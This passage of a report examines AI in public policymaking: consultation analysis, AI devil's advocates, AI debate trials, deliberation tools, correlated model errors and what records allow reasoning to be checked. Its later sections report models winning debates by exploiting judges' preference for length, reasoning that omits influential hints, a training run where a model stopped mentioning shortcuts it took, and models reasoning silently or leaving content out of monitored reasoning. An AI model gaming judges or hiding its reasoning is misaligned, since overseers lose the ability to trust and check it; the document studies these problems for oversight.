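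An average F1 score is also a poor measure of whether the tool catches rare objections. The evaluators calculate F1 for each response and then take the mean. If a reviewer finds two themes and Consult finds only one of them, the response scores 0.67. If each of the ten missed objections in the heating example came in a separate response, alongside one other theme that the tool identified correctly, missing all ten would lower the average over 1,000 responses by about 0.003.

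Makinson and colleagues argue that policy depends more on the order of the themes than on exact numbers, and that corrections barely changed the order. But on the question they used as an example, the corrections swapped the top two themes. Consult had counted 318 answers for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. In the benefits evaluation, themes moved by half a place on average, but the Incubator for AI left out any theme with fewer than 5% of the answers. This cutoff is reasonable in a test of rankings, since a few answers can move a small theme several places, but it would exclude an objection that 40 people in 1,000 raised.

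Reviewers in the same evaluation marked 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200, as making a point that no theme covered. This is good evidence that the list of themes had not missed a common view, and the rate was almost identical for people with and without a disability. Consult could not choose that option, so only the reviewers could flag unexpected points, and they typically spent 19 seconds on an answer.

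The savings are easier to establish. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses on water regulation in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Existing methods often rely on consultants and can cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Even if the experts' time cost £50 an hour, checking would add only £1,100. Staff also spend time agreeing the themes, which the Scottish officials found slow and tiring.

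According to the same government announcement, Consult matched at least one of the two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match and the groups had one, so the F1 scores are the better comparison. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the exercise, received 50,114 responses, but 48,345 of them came through four organised campaigns. One campaign's 970 responses followed a single template. Policy experts read each long submission from regulators, water companies and environmental groups individually. This was a sensible way to protect the technical evidence, but a member of the public can also make the decisive point.

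By September 2026 the Incubator was testing Consult on a few live consultations and had stopped taking new ones. A wider release was planned for 2027. Local planners are trying a similar tool, PlanAI. The housing ministry's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) describes a trial with five more planning authorities.

### Caputo's three layers for US rulemaking

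Consult is used after people have responded. Caputo proposes using AI earlier as well, in the US process known as notice and comment. An agency must publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and answer the significant objections before it issues the final version. A recent revision of a federal air-quality standard received 700,000 comments. Caputo argues that agencies that receive this many comments prioritize those that threaten a lawsuit, while many people affected by a rule never learn that it exists. The proposal has three layers, and no agency has tested it yet.

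In the first layer, the agency would publish an AI-written explanation of the rule, with a chatbot to answer questions about it. Both would cite the technical documents and assumptions in the administrative record, the material before the agency when it acted. A landlord could ask what the rule changes for a small building and trace the answer to its source. The explanations would not be legally binding. Caputo's main worry here is propaganda, since an agency could stress a rule's benefits and play down its costs without saying anything false. Accurate citations would not prevent this, because an explanation could still leave out the study that counts against the rule. To limit propaganda, the law would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them. An independent body would check samples of the chatbot's answers, and a slanted explanation could be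 grounds for overturning the rule in court.

The second layer would help people write their comments. Commenters would answer questions about how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer, and the system would then direct them to the relevant part of the record. A tenant who knows only that a new form is impossible to fill in could turn that into an objection the agency has to answer. Caputo concedes that set questions may force unusual concerns into ready-made categories, and would therefore keep a free-text option. Companies and lobby groups will also be able to afford better AI than ordinary people. Caputo replies that these groups already dominate the process, so free public tools may help ordinary commenters more. That is plausible, but it depends on people knowing about the rule.

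In the third layer, AI would group comments by the issues they raise, and the agency would answer each group and publish how it weighted different kinds of comment. Thousands of identical letters would count as a sign of public concern but not as thousands of separate pieces of evidence. This would handle campaigns more openly than a simple total does. It would also share Consult's weakness, because a single comment that exposes a legal or scientific error may not form a group. The agency must answer significant objections however few people raise them, so somebody would still have to look through the comments that fit no group.

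Synthetic comments also make grouping harder. One organisation can generate them in bulk and submit them as if they came from many people, and because AI can word each one differently, a search for duplicates may miss them. Caputo writes that they are already flooding rulemakings, but the source cited is a January 2023 article whose title is a question about whether ChatGPT will break the process, so the present scale is uncertain. The suggested defences are identity checks and tools that detect AI-written text. Caputo admits that the detection tools are still at an early stage, and they would also flag people who used AI to express a real concern, as the second layer invites them to do. Identity checks avoid that problem but may deter people who have reason to fear being identified.

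Caputo also warns that companies supplying these systems could gain leverage over the agencies that depend on them. Agencies would need the right to audit the systems and switch suppliers, and staff who can test the systems. Publishing the code helps too. The Incubator has published the code for Consult, so other teams can inspect how it generates and assigns themes, or run their own version.

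## Can AI help officials challenge and debate a proposal?

Officials can gather sound evidence and still adopt a bad proposal if nobody looks for the case against it. The Robodebt plan, for example, reached cabinet without the legal advice that contradicted it. A language model can now list objections to any draft within seconds, but experiments since 2024 have had mixed results on whether people decide better after reading them.

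### How people organise dissent

A devil's advocate is a group member who argues against the group's preferred option, whatever they privately think of it. A red team is a separate group that attacks a plan from outside, as an opponent would. Officials can also use competing analyses, which test several explanations against the same evidence. In the heating-grant case, an analyst might list three possible reasons take-up fell during the trial: the new rules, a longer application form and a mild winter. The analyst would then look for evidence that could rule out each one. A fall in claims fits all three, so the 12% figure in the minister's briefing is no reason to blame the rules rather than the weather.

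These methods take time. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocacy with dialectic inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a counter-plan built on opposing assumptions. Of the 25 groups given a complex planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

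US intelligence agencies have made some of these habits compulsory through Directive 203. The directive grew out of the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, according to the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard. The current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, explain any change from earlier judgements, and name developments that would alter their view.

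The directive also gives words of probability fixed meanings. "Likely" means a 55–80% chance, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because "likely" describes the event and "high confidence" describes the evidence. Under these rules, a policy officer who wrote that narrower eligibility cuts take-up by 12% would also have had to say where the figure came from, what else could explain it, and how likely the same effect was nationally.

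Each agency must review its own reports against the standards. An ombuds hears analysts' confidential complaints about bias or political pressure, although analysts must normally try their own agency's procedures first. This gives dissenters another way to raise such concerns after losing an argument in a meeting. However, the directive fits only part of a ministry's work, because it forbids analysts to favour a policy and ministers expect their officials to recommend one.

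### Why assigned dissent is weaker

Requiring somebody to object does not ensure that anyone believes the objection. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether that belief matters. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some versions, another person argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical because the researchers had written them in advance.

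Participants who faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced when they faced either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real view was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says this is because people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

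An AI model told to attack a proposal is also an assigned dissenter. Since Nemeth's arguments were the same in both conditions, better-written objections may not solve the problem. Unlike a junior official, however, a model has no career to protect. An official may also read the model's objection, come to believe it, and raise it sincerely. Nemeth's experiments did not test this, and they measured thinking and ideas more than whether groups reached correct decisions.

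### A model as devil's advocate

The first major trial used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 120 online groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Every group saw a prediction from a statistical model that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. In most groups, GPT-3.5 argued against either that prediction or the group's majority opinion. It asked a few questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

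Groups with a devil's advocate were significantly more accurate than groups without one only when GPT-3.5 replied throughout the discussion and attacked the prediction. The gain was small, and none of the four designs reliably stopped groups from following wrong predictions. Attacking the majority's opinion had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the arguments were unconvincing or that they made people less confident and less willing to talk. For a ministry, this favours asking a model to attack a specific claim or forecast rather than oppose whatever the meeting seems to want.

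In an earlier study, members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. In a newer trial, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups in which three people played senior staff and one played a junior who preferred a different option. When an AI system posted counterarguments after every eight turns, juniors' average satisfaction with the process rose from 3.79 to 4.92, but final decisions hardly changed. Across the study, about 80% of decisions matched what the seniors wanted. Officials who judge a challenge exercise by feedback forms could therefore drop one that works or keep one that only makes people feel heard.

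Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the junior by letting them send the system a private message, which it paraphrased and posted as its own view among its other counterarguments. Juniors' ratings of psychological safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17, and their satisfaction dropped to 2.92. Some seniors said in interviews that they had ignored the comments because they came from an AI. The junior's sincere objection looked like one the system had been assigned to make, and the junior had to watch colleagues dismiss it. The decision record would also not show that a member of staff had objected.

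### Debate between two models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on Covid-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Each judge first recorded an answer and a confidence level. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing references, and the judge could question either copy before giving a final answer. In other sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

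In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with newer models and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each round, so neither had the last word. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after each procedure.

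| Study | Claims | Judge | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Covid-19 | People | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | People | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% to 76.6% | 85.3% to 79.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 84.9% to 90.4% |

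In both studies, people did better after a debate but no better after hearing one adviser. In the study with the larger gain, though, the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of their improvement only brought them up to chance.

In the Covid-19 study, judges kept a correct answer only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued against it. An official who asks one assistant to make the case for an option faces a similar risk. But real assistants are right more than half the time, so the study's comparison of debate with a single adviser probably exaggerates the average benefit of debate.

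Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of small groups of people who had each read a debate. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A team could therefore ask its members to write down their verdicts before they meet, which takes almost no effort.

A ministry could save staff time by letting another model judge, but this is riskier, as the two AI rows of the table suggest. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two.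 It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony.

One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single critique would also suit an office better than a staged debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposal. A model assigned to oppose every proposal will object to good ones too, and busy readers will learn to skip its objections.

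All these experiments used questions with known answers. In the heating case, two models could usefully debate whether the trial changed eligibility or only the application form, because someone can check the answer. Whether the savings justify colder homes has no known answer to check against, so a debate about it can only set out considerations for the minister to weigh.

### When judges are misled

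Rhetoric can influence a debate's verdict even when the question has a correct answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use extra length, jargon, faulty logic or an early claim meant to frame what followed. Verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right.

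The study does not show which device works best, since none had a significant effect alone. It also overstates the effect of average rhetoric, because it included only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge. But it did not tailor the arguments to individual readers, as a system that knows a minister's interests could.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The difference may not be due to speaking order, because there were only four stories and each always presented the sides in the same order, so two of the stories may simply have been harder. Officials can balance out any effect of order by having half the readers see one side first and half see the other first.

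Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that used the device, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% against 63%). Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may already have been more careful readers, but a reader of policy papers can copy their habit by opening the evaluation before deciding which summary sounds better.

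Models can also learn to win debates by exploiting the judge's biases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Training with a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. In early runs without a word limit, however, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for nuance. Long critiques could mislead a tired official in the same way.

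### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help a group look for common ground. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions depend on free and reasoned discussion. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it with members of the British public.

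Participants worked in small groups but never spoke to each other. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a policy question. A language model used the opinions to draft many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and showed participants the leading statements. Participants ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then drafted revised statements, and the group chose again.

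The experiments involved 5,734 people. Some participants acted as mediators and wrote statements from the same opinions the AI received. Group members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The winning statements generally kept the majority's position while including the dissenters' criticisms. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of about 200 people produced similar results.

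The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the study does not show that the system beats a trained facilitator. The system also could not check facts, so a group could unite behind a false claim. Melanie Garson, a conflict-resolution specialist at University College London, warned when the study appeared that some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement but suffer most from the result. In the heating consultation, tenants who pay for heating through their rent are one such minority.

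People can also agree on a statement because it is vague. Nearly everyone in the heating debate could endorse a statement that help should go to those who need it most, but the ministry would still not know whom to exclude. Asking people to apply the agreed statement to particular cases, and checking whether they still agree, would be a fairer measure of common ground.

### Helping a group share what it knows

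Later experiments gave AI a smaller role, managing the discussion and leaving the conclusion to the group. They used a hidden-profile task, in which each member has some facts that the others lack and the group must combine them to find the best option. Government meetings are often like this. For example, the finance team may know the cost, a regional office the complaints and a lawyer the risk.

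*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a trial in which 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. As a facilitator, GPT-4o got people to share more information, mainly by encouraging the least engaged members to contribute, but neither it nor human facilitators significantly improved the final choice.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a better result with GPT-5 in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose between job candidates. After each message, the system rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate, and it stepped in only if a rating passed a threshold. It was not told which candidate was best. With its help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

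That increase does not show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the system combined it with summaries and prompts. The increase also reflects agreement as well as judgement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with the system were far more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from winning over the last member of a group whose majority was already right. In a policy meeting, that member may have an objection worth recording.

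The participants were strangers typing to each other about a question with one right answer. Officials know each other, defend their departments' interests and have to keep working together, so a ministry should treat these results as a reason to run its own trial.

### What officials and citizens can decide

Officials deliberate to test advice. They can settle which evidence the ministry relies on, which options it puts forward and how serious the objections are. The responsible official still makes the decision, and may reject even the unanimous view of a review panel, whether human or AI.

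Citizens can show officials what people outside government would accept after thinking about a problem, which officials cannot learn by talking among themselves. They can make recommendations, rank priorities and object to the way officials have framed a question. Their conclusions are not binding unless the law makes them so. Ireland kept advice separate from the decision when it reconsidered its constitutional ban on abortion. A citizens' assembly recommended change, a parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, and voters decided in a 2018 referendum.

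A statement from the Habermas Machine gets its authority from the people who endorsed it. It has less standing than an assembly's recommendation unless the participants were properly selected and had a chance to hear evidence. If a ministry generated a statement from old consultation responses without asking anyone to approve it, the result would be only a summary, with the problems of consultation analysis described earlier.

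### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Organisations often add a second reviewer in the hope of catching what the first one missed. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in a set of briefings. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they fail on exactly the same faults, both will miss 20%, and the second reviewer has added nothing but cost. For cases in between, where each reviewer misses a share *p* and *r* is the correlation between their misses:

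Share missed by both = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the share of faults that get through is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%, instead of the 4% that the ministry might have expected.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, chance alone would produce 33% agreement. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. A government that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects, even if they come from different developers.

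The same wrong answer from several models is worse than the same omission, because the reader takes agreement as confirmation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) describes a related problem, in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If one model drafts a briefing and a similar one approves it, the approval is weak evidence that the briefing is sound.

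Discussion between AI models can make their judgments less accurate. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold conflicting beliefs, then had them deliberate in panels after a debate. In three-judge panels made up of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Requiring consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in seven-judge panels that mixed models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so mixing models may not explain the whole gain.

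A ministry that uses one model to check another should therefore pick dissimilar models, collect each model's findings before it sees the other's, and avoid forcing them to agree. Staff can also test how often the models miss the same faults by planting 50 known faults in old briefings, running both models on them, and counting the faults that both miss. If each model misses ten and their errors are independent, they would miss about two in common. If they miss eight in common, the second review adds little, because it catches only two of the ten faults that the first missed.

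Using different models does not help if they read the same incomplete file. Two excellent reviewers of the West Midlands Police advice could have confirmed that it matched a selective set of documents, but neither would have found the missing accounts from Denmark and Greece without looking beyond that set. A library search is a better second check for an invented source than another model, and a phone call to the evaluator is a better one for a misreported trial, because these checks fail for different reasons from a language model.

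### Who instructs the challenger

Whoever runs a system can steer the challenge without changing the evidence. In the heating case, the finance team might tell a model to attack the proposal's implementation but not its purpose. The minister would receive ten sharp objections about forms and deadlines, and none about people losing help. In a debate, the operator chooses the question and the two positions. With a mediator, the operator also chooses the rule that turns individual rankings into a winner. The system's own tendencies also matter, since the trials by Liu and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues show that an argument's length and style can win votes that the evidence does not justify.

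Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found labels and general warnings to be an insufficient defence, and they propose a checklist modelled on those used in courts and debating competitions. Before choosing a side, a judge would check what evidence supports each claim, whether the logic holds, and whether each side answered the other's points. Such lists have made human judges' decisions more consistent, but nobody has yet shown that they protect people who judge AI debates.

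Other safeguards limit what the operator can do. Someone who does not sponsor the proposal could write the challenger's instructions, and the minister could see them along with the objections. Both sides would get the same word limit and access to the same files. An official would open the sources behind the two or three claims the decision depends on. For public deliberation, organisers could publish the instructions and the voting rule, and let participants compare the final statement with the opinions they submitted. No trial has tested this combination in a working ministry. Publishing the instructions is the easiest part, and it would let an outsider see that the finance team had told the model not to question the purpose of the cut.

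## What must a record contain for others to check the reasoning?

The easiest thing to add to a record of AI-assisted work is the model's own account of how it reached its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text takes little space to store. But researchers have tested how far readers can trust this account, and the results are poor enough that a ministry should not rely on it alone.

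### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

A model's stated reasoning is faithful if the steps it writes down match the process that produced its answer. That process is hard to inspect, so researchers usually look for behaviour that the written steps fail to explain. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer the user seemed to favour. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

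Those two models are now old. Young gave the same kind of test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions. Depending on the model, they acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Some of the spread may come from the measurement, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

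When a hint played on their tendency to agree with the user, the models Young tested acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. An official who writes "the minister is minded to narrow eligibility" before asking about the evidence gives this kind of hint. The saved prompt will show the hint even if the model's explanation leaves it out, which makes the prompt more useful to a checker than the explanation.

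In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working that models produced before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers. A ministry that saves only the answer therefore loses the text most likely to contain an acknowledgement. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the working, or none of it, so buyers should ask about this before signing a contract.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions and supported it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. An official can run a similar test in a minute by asking whether take-up fell more in the trial region than elsewhere, then asking in a new conversation whether it fell more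 elsewhere than in the trial region. If the assistant answers yes to both, neither explanation is worth filing as a reason.

### Why the explanations may become less informative

Developers can accidentally make a model's reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by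 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them. A ministry that pays a supplier to adapt a model should be wary of rewarding explanations that reviewers like, because the model may learn to write acceptable explanations without changing how it reaches its answers.

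Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, uses "monitorability" to mean how readily overseers can catch a system doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

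In one test, AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An official could choose which of two evaluations to cite in far less than 40 minutes, so a model like this may be able to make that choice without writing anything down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use.

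AISI still considers monitoring useful, and stated reasoning can give a checker something to follow up. If the model writes that it used a draft because it could not open the final report, somebody should find the final report. But the model may also have used the draft without saying so.

### Officials rationalise too

Defenders of AI advice can fairly reply that an official may also settle on an outcome for one reason and write down another, and that nobody can inspect an official's mind either. Courts have long worried about this. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a 2020 ruling in which the US Supreme Court limited review to the grounds an agency gave when it acted. The court treated reasons supplied later as suspect "post hoc rationalization". An agency may expand on its original reason but may not add a new one. Judge Cooper took a similar view in the teen-pregnancy case.

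A rule about timing stops officials from improving their reasons after a challenge, but it cannot establish that the first reasons were sincere. English courts avoid this problem by looking mostly at the process. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) says judges ask whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, avoided any appearance of bias and made the decision themselves. A judge can answer most of these questions from documents and testimony without knowing what the official privately thought.

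The comparison with people is therefore a reason to trust both kinds of explanation less. Whether a minister or a model wrote the reasons, a reviewer should test them against the evidence and prefer the version from the time of the decision. A committee can question an official and compare the answers with emails. But an assistant asked a month later why it chose the 12% figure will generate a new explanation, which has the same weakness as reasons a department writes after a lawsuit.

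### What a checker can test directly

A checker can learn a good deal about a piece of advice without trusting what the model wrote about itself, starting by reading the sources. The record needs to include the passage behind each important claim. With only a title and a link, the checker might have to search a 90-page evaluation for one number.

Calculations are the easiest part of the reasoning to make reliable. A model can write a formula or a short program to produce the result, and anyone can run it again. Young describes earlier research that translates a question into code before solving it. This method suits arithmetic but doesn't help in judging how much a factor such as a mild winter matters.

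A list of alternatives lets a checker look for an option that nobody considered. In the heating case, the ministry could keep the present rules and pay each household slightly less. If the record omits that option, the minister may never have seen it. A checker can also compare each objection with the recorded answer. Suppose respondents to the consultation warn that the new rules would exclude tenants who pay for heating through their rent, and the recorded answer is that the ministry will publicise the scheme widely. A reader needs no knowledge of energy policy to see that this does not address the objection.

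The most revealing test is often to change an input and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose that 80,000 households would still qualify under the narrower rules, that half of them claim now, and that the minister will accept the plan only if at most 5,000 of those 40,000 claimants drop out. If take-up falls by 12 per cent, 4,800 households drop out and the plan goes ahead, but if it falls by 12 percentage points, from 50% to 38%, 9,600 drop out and the plan fails. Even if the figure does mean 12 per cent, the plan would fail at any drop above 12.5 per cent. A figure from one region in one winter is too little evidence for a margin that small, and the minister should know how close the limit is before signing.

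Officials can run the same kind of test on the model. They might remove the sentence about the minister's preference, swap the order of the options or leave out one study, and then compare the answers. Young describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers altered the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot by task. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in one step, that step probably did little to produce it.

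### The reviewability framework

These tests require kept records. Cobbe and colleagues, a Cambridge research group, offer a method called reviewability for deciding what to keep. They argue that reviewers often need to see the whole process around a system more than its inner workings, because many problems start with the system's purpose or people's assumptions about it. Their framework covers automated decisions about people and organisations, including those where a system only supplies information to a human. They wrote it before ministries had chatbots, but its four stages apply to policy advice with little change.

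The process starts when managers decide to commission a system. They should record the problem it is meant to solve, what it will replace, any assessment of its risks, and the terms on which they bought it. Contracts are important because suppliers can otherwise withhold information. In one Australian case, an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rent subsidies because the third party that owned the system claimed intellectual property protection.

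When building a model, developers should record where the data came from, how they cleaned it, which methods they tried, how the model performed in tests, and what they used as a stand-in for anything they could not measure. Grades, for example, are a common but imperfect stand-in for a student's success. A ministry that buys a general-purpose model will know little of this and must rely on what the supplier discloses, but it can still test the assistant on its own files and keep the results. Caputo's proposed Model and System Dossier would require US agencies to document such evaluations.

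Records of the decision-making stage should show how staff learned to use the system, what they entered, what it produced, what appeared on their screens and what they did next. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, since daily practice tends to drift from the official procedure. The heating ministry's manual may require officers to open every source, but only a usage log can show whether anyone opened the evaluation. This stage also covers what follows a decision, including how the ministry announces it and what effects it has.

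The last stage is investigation. Organisations should record why they carried out each audit, what it found and what they changed as a result. They should also record what they disclosed, to whom and in what form, and who has looked at the logs.

Cobbe and colleagues warn against keeping everything. Complete logs take up a lot of storage, expose private information about staff and the public, and can give a reviewer too much to read. They argue that the information kept should be relevant to the people likely to ask for it, accurate, proportionate and understandable. They also warn of "unwitting opacity", in which staff don't think to record something that later turns out to matter.

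Automatic logging provides only part of the record others need to check the reasoning. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive measures, which capture events automatically, from active ones, which need a person to write something down. A log can capture an officer's question and the AI assistant's summary, but someone has to write down why the officer believed the summary and what the finance team said about it in the corridor.

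### Record sufficiency

Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of individual records to others. Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, proposes a format for recording the moment when someone gives an uncertain claim a status that others will rely on. Organisations usually keep the inputs to such a decision and its outcome, but often lose the step between them. Later readers then take the status to mean more than it did. In the heating case, an officer takes this step by accepting the 12% figure as evidence for the briefing.

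Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and a reader with only the record and its cited sources can explain the status, see its limits, work through the decision again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four purposes by asking what a reader could no longer do if one answer were missing.

Brandes then tried the questions on real records. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must state their reasons when they restrict a user's content, and they file these statements in a public database. The table shows how well 25 statements from 25 platforms answered each question.

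| Question | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Who or what decided? | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| What does the status not establish? | 0 | 5 | 20 |
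| What must stay true for it to hold? | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Can someone work through the decision again? | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The statements generally named who decided and what happened. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for facts. The poor result in the last row is less serious than it looks, because platforms must tell the affected user how to appeal, but the public database has no field for that information. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

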